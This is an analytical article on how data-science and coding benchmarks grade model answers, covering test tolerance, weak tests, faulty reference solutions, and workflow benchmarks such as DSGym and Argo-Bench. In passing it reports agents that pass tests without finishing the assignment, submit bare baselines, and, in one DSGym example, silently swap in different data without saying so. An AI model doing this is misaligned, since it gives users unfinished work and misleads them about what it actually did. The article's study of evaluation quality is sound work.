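GPT-3.5-turbo solved 31.1% of the Matplotlib tasks, ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 23.8% and the generally stronger GPT-4o at 21.0%. GPT-3.5-turbo also narrowly beat GPT-4o on Seaborn, but lost to it on all eight libraries without image grading. GPT-4o may have made more layout choices of its own, which lower the score in the image comparison. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed only 2.2% of the Matplotlib tasks, which is hard to explain by poor charts alone because the threshold is so lenient. Some answers may have crashed or returned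 the chart in a form the harness could not use.

Codex-002 scored highest on Matplotlib among the libraries in DS-1000. A Matplotlib chart passes if its image exactly matches the reference. If it doesn't, the test inspects the chart's parts in code. For example, when the instruction is to plot y over x with blue dashed grid lines, the test checks that grid lines exist and are blue. This lets the model choose everything the user didn't mention, although a test that checks only those two properties would also accept solid lines.

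The DS-1000 results make the DSCodeBench scores weak evidence that models were bad at visualization. They don't prove that models were good at it, because the charts in DS-1000 are simpler. To find out whether the low scores reflect bad charts, Ouyang and colleagues could have people look at 50 of GPT-4o's rejected charts and count how many match the description.

### SciPy and LightGBM

A technical fault probably affected the SciPy results of all seven open models. Their SciPy scores fell from one version of DSCodeBench to the next, while those of all three GPT models rose. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, dropped from 22.0% to 3.6%, which means it solved about four of the 112 tasks.

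GPT-4o solves 163 more tasks than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B overall, and about 50 of that lead comes from SciPy. Without SciPy, GPT-4o would still be clearly ahead, but its lead would shrink from 16.3 to 12.8 points.

Each of the seven open models has the same LightGBM score, to three decimal places, in both versions, even though the descriptions became much longer. GPT-4o's score rose from 15.4% to 29.0%. Seven exact matches are very unlikely if the researchers reran the open models, so they probably reused the old results. If so, the GPT models had fuller descriptions than the open models in the published LightGBM comparison.

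### Counting libraries and covering real use

A longer list of libraries does not always cover much more of what people do. Two of the three libraries that DSCodeBench adds overlap with ones already in DS-1000, since Seaborn is built on Matplotlib and Keras has long come with TensorFlow.

Covering more libraries also makes each library's score less precise. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks and 62 libraries, according to Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. If each task belonged to a single library, each library would have about 18 tasks, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. DSCodeBench averages 100 tasks per library, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

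Designers could choose libraries and weights from data on actual use. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 requirements files, in which GitHub projects list the libraries they need. They preferred these to download counts, which include many automatic installations. The files also showed that many projects use releases that are several years old, so a benchmark with older versions can still be realistic. The data leaves out private projects, and a requirements file doesn't show how often a project calls a library.

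Models also favour the same popular libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across hundreds of varied tasks, and that NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the top three for every model. Benchmarks like DS-1000 therefore resemble the code that models write when no library is specified, but are less informative about how models perform on projects that already depend on other libraries.

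Readers can partly correct for this by weighting the library scores to match their own work. For someone whose work is 60% pandas, 20% NumPy and 20% Matplotlib, GPT-4o's DSCodeBench score would be 0.6 × 36.6 + 0.2 × 40.5 + 0.2 × 21.0, or 34.3%. This doesn't work for a library with no score in the table, such as a company's internal library.

Scores on popular libraries probably overstate how well models use specialized or private ones. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that models often misuse specialized libraries because their training data contains little code that uses them. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) uses two public libraries first released in 2024 as stand-ins for private ones. Its annotators favoured tasks that combine several functions and left out those that a single obvious call could solve. The two libraries are a reasonable substitute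 for now, but later models' training data will include more code that uses them.

Fast-changing libraries cause similar trouble. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, found at least one library-related error in 84 of 100 files written by language models. That figure overstates the harm because it includes unused imports, which rarely stop a program from working. They also built an agent that consults documentation and checks its own code, and tested it on 300 tasks from real uses of AI application frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen. The agent reduced library-related errors by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5. A benchmark that forbids looking things up will therefore underestimate how well a model can work with an unfamiliar library when it has the documentation.

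## How strictly answers are tested

DSCodeBench's image comparison can reject a correct chart because its legend has moved, or accept a wrong one because most of the image is white background. Exact comparison often fails for other data-science outputs too, though charts are an extreme case.

### Why data-science code is hard to grade

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and two correct programs that add up the same column in a different order can disagree in the last digits. A test therefore needs a tolerance. By default, NumPy's `allclose` function accepts a result a for an expected value b if

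|a − b| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |b|

This works well for an average of 250 but badly for a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) of 0.000000002, because a result four times as large would still pass.

Random outputs need a different kind of tolerance, so DS-1000 checks them with a statistical test. At the usual 5% threshold, such a test rejects a correct program one time in 20. A lower threshold rejects fewer correct programs but lets more small errors through.

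Many requests also have several valid answers. Lai and colleagues note that users often don't specify the colours of a chart or the settings of a learning algorithm, so two correct programs can return different results. The annotators therefore had to decide task by task what to accept. They also had to build complex inputs, such as whole tables with missing values and duplicate rows.

### Tests and code checks in DS-1000

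The DS-1000 annotators turned the example in each Stack Overflow question into a test and then added more by hand. Tasks have 1.6 tests on average, with library averages ranging from 1.0 for Matplotlib to 2.0 for NumPy.

In 19.4% of the tasks, a *surface-form constraint* checks whether the code uses, or avoids, a particular function or keyword, as well as testing the output. For example, a user whose loop is too slow may want NumPy to process the whole array at once. Another loop would pass the output tests but wouldn't help the user, so the constraint rejects it. Unlike BLEU, this check looks at only one detail, so the rest of the code can vary.

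These constraints are most common in NumPy, where 36.4% of tasks have one, compared with 12.0% in pandas and none in Matplotlib. They are a crude substitute for measuring speed. A ban on `for` would allow an equally slow `while` loop but reject a harmless loop over three column names. Timing the code would be more direct, but running times vary between machines.

To find out how often the grading is wrong, Lai and colleagues drew ten tasks from each of the seven libraries, collected 40 answers per task from Codex-002 and reviewed all 2,800 by hand. Of the answers that passed, 1.8% were wrong (the *false discovery rate*). Of the answers that failed, 0.5% were correct.

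The tests accepted at least one wrong answer on 5.7% of tasks and rejected at least one correct answer on 5.7%. Lai and colleagues cite a wrong-acceptance rate of 60% for APPS, but note that it was measured with a different model and method.

The audit is good evidence that a few careful tests can work well, but its figures are rough. The 5.7% is four tasks out of a sample of 70, so the true share for the whole benchmark could plausibly be from 2% to 14%. The 1.8% is uncertain too, because all the wrong answers behind it came from those four tasks. That rate may also differ for current models, which get more answers right but probably make subtler mistakes.

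### Two hundred random inputs

For each task, DSCodeBench has a script that generates 200 test inputs by default. For `contrastive_loss`, each input consists of two arrays of random numbers, with 2 to 128 rows of 16 to 512 numbers each, and a random T between 0.01 and 1. The harness compares the outputs of the model's code with those of the reference solution. Users can change the number of tests and the random seed that determines the inputs.

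These tests use random values of T, so they will almost always catch a function that leaves out the factor 2T. The worked example in the problem description doesn't catch this error because it uses T = 0.5, which makes the factor equal to 1.

Other mistakes show up less often. If a faulty solution is right on a share q of the inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability

qⁿ

| Share of inputs the solution gets right | Chance of passing 2 tests | Chance of passing 200 tests |
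|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 82% |

Two hundred random tests have about an 18% chance of catching an error that affects one input in a thousand, roughly the same chance that two tests have of catching an error that affects one input in ten. Raising the chance of catching the rarer error to 95% would take about 3,000 tests.

These tests would miss some errors no matter how many were run. For example, `contrastive_loss` scales each row of numbers to length 1. The reference solution uses PyTorch's `normalize`, which guards against dividing by zero. If a model writes the division by hand, its code may return "not a number" for a row of zeros. Such rows can occur in real data, but the script's random numbers will practically never produce one.

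A person who anticipates an error needs only one test to catch it. For example, the DS-1000 task about columns with "spike" in their names includes a column named exactly "spike", which a script generating random names would be very unlikely to produce.

### If one correct output were enough

Ouyang and colleagues also counted the answers that passed some but not all of their tests. With these counts, one can calculate the score under a much more lenient rule, where an answer is correct if it passes at least one of its tests. No selection from the 200 tests could give a higher score than this rule. The second and third columns are averages over three runs of the 1,000 tasks.

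| Model | Passed all tests | Passed only some | Score if one test were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 391.7 | 105.0 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 342.3 | 77.3 | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 307.3 | 82.3 | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 228.7 | 45.7 | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 222.3 | 51.0 | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 212.7 | 49.0 | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 205.0 | 48.0 | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 162.7 | 47.0 | 21.0% |
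| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 116.3 | 28.7 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 76.3 | 27.0 | 10.3% |

If partly correct answers were accepted, GPT-4o's score would rise from 39.2% to 49.7%, and about a fifth of its accepted answers would be wrong. Partly correct answers would make up 17% to 26% of each model's new total. The order of all ten models would stay the same because the lenient rule helps them all to a similar degree. Only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B would come close to swapping places, as the gap between them would shrink from about six tasks to one.

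### EvalPlus: eighty times as many tests

The strongest claim that weak tests distort rankings comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests in HumanEval from 9.6 to 764.1 per task, which produced HumanEval+. (Their starting figure is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 because they counted the random checks that a few tasks run.)

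EvalPlus used ChatGPT to suggest about 30 difficult inputs for each task, based on the reference solution. A program then created about 1,000 more by making small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus compares each answer's output with that of the reference solution.

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose the error, but an added test did.

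Almost all of the 26 models scored lower on HumanEval+, and Liu and colleagues named four pairs of models that switched order. They compared these pairs using a single answer per task, generated by always taking the most likely next word. The last two columns show pass@1 for the 200 answers per task that they also sampled at random.

| Model | Single answer, HumanEval | Single answer, HumanEval+ | Random answers, HumanEval | Random answers, HumanEval+ |
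|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 14.6% | 12.8% | 16.6% | 14.2% |
| InCoder 1.3B | 12.2% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 10.3% |

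When each model gives a single answer, WizardCoder and Phind both overtake ChatGPT on HumanEval+, SantaCoder overtakes the larger InCoder, and Vicuna overtakes the smaller InCoder. When answers are sampled randomly, none of these four pairs changes order. For example, Phind is ahead of ChatGPT on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, and WizardCoder is about eight points behind ChatGPT on both.

The changes in ranking were also small. ChatGPT originally led Phind by three tasks out of 164, and WizardCoder later led ChatGPT by two. EvalPlus is therefore strong evidence that weak tests inflate scores, but it offers only limited evidence that they misrank models.

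Most of the added tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected a small set that averaged 16.1 tests per task, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set. They chose tests that ran each branch of the reference code, caught deliberately planted bugs or rejected wrong answers from other models. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on tests chosen only to run every branch, since running a line of code doesn't guarantee that a mistake in it will change the output. It scored 78.7% on tests chosen only to reject other models' wrong answers.

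DSCodeBench already has thousands of wrong answers from ten models, so it could use the same method and search for inputs on which the partly correct ones fail.

### When the reference solution is wrong

More tests do not help if the expected answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One of these solutions, `valid_date`, should check whether a date exists, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject every date on the 31st of a month.

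If a benchmark takes its expected outputs from a faulty reference solution, adding tests makes a correct answer more likely to fail. Suppose the reference is wrong only for dates on the 31st of a month. There are seven such dates in an ordinary year, so a correct function would disagree with the reference on about 2% of random dates. It would have a 96% chance of passing two tests but only a 2% chance of passing 200.

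Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions for HumanEval+. The manual checks in DSCodeBench can catch a mismatch between a task's code and its description. But a model wrote the description from the code, so a mistake in the code could appear in both.

The generator scripts also depend on the reference code being right, because a language model revises them until no input crashes that code. If the reference function crashes on a table with missing values, the revised script may produce only complete tables, and no test will then show whether a model's function handles missing values properly.

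Some inputs should be dropped because no sensible program could accept them. A crash alone doesn't show whether the input or the reference code is at fault, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit rules for valid inputs, such as "n must be greater than 0", for 83 of the 164 tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass in SWE-bench

Agents tested on SWE-bench submit a *patch*, a set of edits to an existing project. Developers write the tests to check their own fix, so the tests can easily miss mistakes that only someone else would make.

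*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, whose `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The task was to make the function handle missing data, and the developers' test had missing values in both columns. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when only x had a missing value. If x and y had the same number of missing values but in different rows, the patch would probably pair the wrong x and y values and fit a wrong curve without any warning.

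The UTBoost team had GPT-4o write additional tests and manually reviewed any disagreement with the developers' fix. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. On these tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. They also found that the harness sometimes misread test names in the log, and correcting this exposed 79 more wrong patches.

Running all the tests a project already has is an improvement that takes less work. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' complete test suites on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

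Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to search for inputs that made a patch behave differently from the developers' fix. They found such inputs for 260 patches and inspected 77 of those patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain, often because the issue didn't specify what should happen. The share of wrong patches in this sample could be anywhere from 29% to 95%. The three agents ranked in the same order when the full test suites were used, and even when all 260 patches counted as failures.

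*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later and more aggressive project by some of the UTBoost team, used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote wrong patches that could still pass, and tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

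The SWE-ABS tests changed the position of all 30 agents, but that count exaggerates the disruption. The milder UTBoost tests moved 24 of the 30, yet the rank correlation with the original order was still 0.98. The correlation was 0.82 with SWE-ABS, which is a real change, but the top five agents had started within 2.4 points of each other, so even modest differences could reorder them.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. The first version of the new tests was too specific to the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and the team corrected those tests by hand. Those 53 tasks still account for 501 of the rejections (23%). The rank correlation without those tasks is 0.86. The team sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error but reported no category for correct patches.

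In one debatable SWE-ABS example, the task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. That could be a bug, but passwords are normally text already, so a good programmer might not have considered the case.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can shrink the set of accepted patches but never enlarge it. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the new tests are better. The new tests must also accept correct solutions that differ from the developers' fix.

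Language models are still poor at writing tests that accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this ability. According to Wu and colleagues, the best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks, but its tests sorted every sampled patch correctly in only 9.2%. That second figure depends on SWE-bench-style tests, which were used to label the patches as correct or incorrect.

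Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. The best agent's original score was 33 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but the SWE-ABS method still lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI looked for tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. The tests checked for features that the description left out in another 18.8%. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its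 tests cover three bugs.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated 5% to 10%, which now looks too low.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI ran an automatic filter on the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall.

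The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the agents' count, weak tests explain at most about 30 of those. To pass the rest, the model must have met unstated or misleading requirements, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the original code, so those passes are poor evidence of programming skill.

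### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, may reject even correct code if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Agents can also pass tests without finishing an assignment. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

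The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written for 95 issues by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who or what had written each patch. All 47 had been accepted into the projects years earlier, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

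After this adjustment, the acceptance rate still averaged 24 points below the test score, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. For scikit-learn alone, the gap was 18 points. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%. Recalculating with those values gives a gap of 16 to 30 points. Inconsistent reviewing is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

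The conditions were harder for the agents than normal work would be because they had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That proportion is far below the rate of faulty tests in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing.

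Maintainers can also distinguish between models with almost equal test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of the 95 issues, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Opus 4 on 60. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, a difference that matters to anyone who has to maintain the code.

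## From single functions to whole workflows

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches, which are finished pieces of work. A DS-1000 answer is usually a few lines, and a DSCodeBench answer is one function whose inputs are already prepared. Several data-science benchmarks from 2026 instead give an agent the data and an assignment, let it work through many steps, and grade what it submits.

### What a whole piece of work adds

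Compared with a single-function task, a workflow task adds data files, an environment to work in, a choice of steps, and one or more deliverables to grade.

The files matter because the agent has to find out what is in them. The description of `contrastive_loss` gives the shape of every array, but few people document a folder of spreadsheets that thoroughly.

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an environment that runs tasks from several data-science benchmarks in the same way. Each agent gets its own notebook in an isolated container. The agent runs code in the notebook, reads the output and decides what to do next. Tables and trained models stay in memory between steps. The agent can read the data files but can't change them, and a separate process grades the result so that the agent can't interfere.

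When agents choose their own steps, they can make mistakes that don't produce an error message. In one DSGym task, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B had to measure how far gene activity in blood cells differs from that in lung cells. It checked the tissue labels and found lung but not blood, so it used lymph node cells instead and got 0.1761. The correct answer was 0.0668. A careful analyst would have searched the rest of the data for blood samples or reported that they were missing. In a single-function task, the designers would already have selected the cells.

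The deliverable can be a number, a chart, a file of predictions, a list of accounts to ban, or a bundle of reports and code.

### A forecasting task from input to verdict

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York City in 2024. The company's records fill a data warehouse, a large database for analysis, with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The simulation includes the city's real increase in minimum pay for delivery workers, from $17.96 to $19.56 an hour, on April 1, 2024.

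In one task, fc-12, the agent has to forecast the true-up for May, a payment that brings couriers' earnings up to the legal minimum. It can see the company's records only up to April 30, so it has just one month of data under the new pay rate. It works in Python, with statistics and machine-learning libraries but no internet access.

The reference solution reads six of the 235 tables and works out the pay rule from them. It then submits a central forecast and a range that should contain the true amount 80% of the time. The harness compares both with the simulation's amount for May, which the agent never sees.

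Tomitsuka and colleagues grade forecasts with the weighted interval score. In its standard form, for a central forecast m, a single 80% range from l to u and an actual value y, the score is

⅔ × (½ |y − m| + 0.1 × (u − l) + d)

Here d is how far y falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. If the actual value is 100 and the central forecast is 90, a range of 80 to 110 scores 5.3, while a range of 88 to 92 scores 8.9. The narrower range scores worse because it is overconfident for a forecast that was off by 10.

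The harness converts this score to a scale from −200 to 100 points, where higher is better. The reference solution earns 94 points. An agent that repeated April's $1.44 million would miss by $1.41 million and get −1.

Tomitsuka and colleagues count a task as solved at 95 points, but their own reference solution scores 94. A fixed cut-off makes sense for a figure that an agent can look up and calculate exactly, but even an excellent forecast will miss by some amount. For forecasting tasks, the average score is therefore more informative than the share of tasks solved.

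The best of the 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks and averaged 59.5 points. Nine models averaged below 35 points. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective. They would rarely make these mistakes if the description named the columns and the formula.

### What a simulated company makes possible

The simulation lets Tomitsuka and colleagues grade decisions by their consequences. In a fraud task, for example, the agent submits a list of accounts to ban. Its score depends on the losses the bans prevent, minus the revenue lost from banning honest customers. A real company could not supply a complete answer key, because it never learns about some of the fraud.

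A simulation also avoids errors by human annotators. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the published reference queries for Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8% of those for BIRD Mini-Dev, two benchmarks for database queries. In Argo-Bench, the answers come from the simulator's records. Its official scores come from a second, private version of the company with different customers and couriers, so memorising the public data doesn't help.

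The disadvantage is that the company is tidier than a real one. Three consultants who work with such databases found the structure realistic, but said the biggest difference from their clients' systems was that it had no outdated tables or conflicting figures. The designers left these out because two conflicting tables could make the right answer depend on an unwritten convention. They also based the fraud they planted on public reports, so an agent that finds all of it might still miss a scheme that nobody has reported.

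### Questions that models can answer without the data

A task can come with a data file that the agent doesn't need. To find out how often this happens, Nie and colleagues ran models without the files on three earlier benchmarks. These were QRData (statistical and causal questions about tables), DAEval (short data-analysis questions), and DiscoveryBench (data-driven discovery).

| Benchmark | Average drop in accuracy without the files | Share of accuracy left |
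|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% |

The last column treats the drops as relative, which seems the most natural reading. A model that answers 60% of QRData correctly with the files would then answer about 36% correctly without them.

Nie and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised answers, used general knowledge or picked up on patterns in the questions. Some QRData questions ask which of two things causes the other. If the two were a town's altitude and its average temperature, a model could answer correctly without opening the table.

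Lucky guesses probably also affect accuracy. The causal questions have three options, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Many DAEval questions require calculated values, which are much harder to guess. This may be why accuracy fell the most on DAEval.

A faulty DAEval task shows how an incomplete answer key can make guessing easier. The task asks whether vaccination rates differ significantly between countries that use different vaccines, and requires a yes-or-no answer and a p-value to four decimal places. The answer key contained only the "no", so a harness that checked only that part would have accepted a random guess half the time.

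Nie and colleagues removed this task during a manual review of the benchmarks, along with others that had ambiguous questions or wrong answers. They then gave the remaining tasks to five leading models without the files, and dropped every task that at least three models answered correctly. On QRData, every model they tested scored lower after this filter. The drops reached about a fifth of the original accuracy and were largest for smaller open models.

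The filter is simple and takes little compute, but it removes some sound tasks. If five models guess independently among three options, at least three of them will be right 21% of the time, so luck alone could remove about a fifth of the three-option questions, even if answering them properly requires the data. The filter also keeps any task that only one or two of the five models can answer without the files.

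The filter also changes the mix of questions. It removes those that most models can guess from general knowledge and keeps those where general knowledge points to the wrong answer, so the filtered set contains a higher proportion of surprising results than ordinary analysis does. This selection may also account for some of the lower scores, because questions with unsurprising answers are probably easier even when models have the data.

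Designers could run a more direct test by altering a table so that the correct answer changes, then counting how often models still give the old one. This would be similar to the semantic perturbations in DS-1000.

Nie and colleagues also had experts write 90 new biology tasks, called DSBio, based on published papers. The expert review they describe doesn't include running the tasks without the files, and two of their published examples look guessable. One asks for a fraction and offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as choices. The other asks which cell type best matches the largest cluster in a sample from the aorta, and the answer is smooth muscle, a major component of the aorta's wall.

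Even so, the highest score on DSBio was 43.3%, from the open model Kimi K2 Instruct, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task behind. The same two models scored above 90% on the cleaned-up DAEval. Both are from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. In samples of failed DSBio attempts by four models, 85% to 96% of the failures came from misunderstanding the biology or misusing specialist libraries. These errors show that general data-analysis benchmarks can miss a large part of the work in a specialised field.

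### Data science or the operation of a computer?

DSGym's agents send code directly to a notebook. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents a complete Linux desktop with a code editor, Jupyter and a web browser. Agents see screenshots and a text list of the on-screen elements, and they act through the graphical interface as a person would.

Four experts wrote the 275 tasks in about 400 hours. They used public datasets and a list of task types based partly on 100 high-ranking notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Agents may use any installed program, and a script checks their final output.

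In one task, the agent gets a table of mobile phones. For each phone, it has to multiply battery power by talk time and divide by weight. It then has to chart the average of this value for each combination of dual-SIM and 4G support, and name the group with the highest average. The analysis takes about ten lines of Python, but on the desktop the agent also has to open the editor, create a file, enter the code correctly, run it and find the result.

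Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.7% of the 275 tasks, the highest score among 15 models. Every open-source agent scored below 1%, solving at most two tasks.

Most of that gap probably comes from operating the computer. Rahman and colleagues rate 5.5% of the tasks, about 15, as easy, with only one or two steps. Each open-source agent must have failed at least 13 of them. In DSGym, where agents only had to write code, the open model Kimi K2 Instruct scored 92.8% on the cleaned-up DAEval and the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.7%. The tasks and models differ, but a lack of data-science skill is unlikely to explain why open models match closed ones at short analyses in a notebook and then fail almost all such analyses on a desktop. Rahman and colleagues also list coordinating tools and finding the right elements on the screen among the common causes of failure.

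Sonnet's own score is harder to interpret because it combines the ability to operate the desktop with the ability to do the analysis. An agent that operates the desktop successfully in 60% of tasks and gets 95% of those analyses right would score 57%, the same as one that operates it successfully in 95% of tasks and gets 60% of those analyses right. To separate the two abilities, researchers could run the same model on the same tasks with direct access to Python. The increase in its score would show how much using the desktop had lowered it.

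Whether the desktop makes DSAgentBench more realistic depends on how people will use the agent. Data scientists work with windows and menus, but a coding agent can usually run commands and edit files directly. Only 10.2% of the tasks use the browser, and most of the rest would make sense without a screen. The score is most useful to someone whose agent has to work in programs that can only be controlled through a graphical interface.

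### Which steps a benchmark covers

A large collection of workflows can still repeat the same few operations. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, tried to measure variety by counting *skills*, their term for recurring operations such as handling missing data.

The team started with 6,510 Stack Overflow solutions and had a language model break each into steps. A program grouped steps with similar meanings, and the model split or merged the groups where necessary. The team repeated this process to form broader groups, then edited the result by hand, ending up with 433 skills.

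Sun and colleagues took the first 102 tasks from real work at Ant Group, a financial technology company, repeatedly adding the task that covered the most skills not yet in the benchmark. They also had public datasets from ten other fields, such as farming and healthcare, but no tasks to go with them, so a language model wrote tasks around combinations of skills that occur together in real solutions, favoring skills the benchmark still lacked. People then edited these tasks and prepared their solutions and grading methods, which added 242 tasks to the benchmark.

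The tasks are long. The average reference solution has 113.6 lines, about five times as many as in DSCodeBench, and uses 23.5 skills.

The real tasks cover only 155 of the 433 skills, and the other 278 appear only in tasks written by the model. The benchmark therefore gets its realism mostly from the real tasks and its breadth from the model-written ones. Separate scores for the two sets would show whether agents do equally well on both.

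Sun and colleagues report that other benchmarks cover between 51 and 281 skills. That comparison favours AgenticDataBench, because Sun and colleagues wrote its tasks until they had covered every skill on their own list. They drew the list from Stack Overflow, so it may leave out skills people seldom ask about online, such as deciding whether a dataset is good enough to use.

Selecting for variety also makes the benchmark less representative of ordinary work. Sun and colleagues removed tasks that repeated familiar patterns, such as always filling missing values with −1, though an analyst may do that every day. Like DevBench, the benchmark is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to predicting how much of someone's work an agent could do.

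The data is limited even for finding weaknesses. Each skill appears in about 19 tasks on average, so a success rate near 50% for one skill has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. A failed task also doesn't show which of its roughly 23 skills caused the failure.

Covering every step doesn't guarantee a good result either. DSGym, by Nie and colleagues, includes difficult Kaggle competitions in which agents build a model and submit its predictions. GPT-5.1, with high reasoning effort, produced a valid submission in 85.7% of the competitions but beat the median human entrant in only 14.3% and won a medal in 4.8%. (The paper lists 54 competitions, but the percentages fit 42, so 4.8% is probably two medals.) Agents often stopped at the first approach that ran. In some image competitions, they submitted a simple median-based baseline without analysing the images. A test that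 checked only whether the program worked would have passed these submissions.

### Almost finished work

For *FrontierChallenge*, the Apodex Team (2026) collected 300 scientific workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry and materials science, and released 97 of them. An agent gets fixed input data and a list of deliverables, which may include a report, tables, figures and working code. The harness awards up to 100 points and checks that the deliverables agree with each other. An agent passes a task only if it scores at least 99.9 points.

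GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 87.9 points, but passed only 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Grok 4.6 passed the same number. Across all combinations of model and harness, average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 points and pass rates from 3.1% to 20.6%. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the highest average was 94.9 points, yet no agent passed any of the six tasks. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a true pass rate of up to about 40%.

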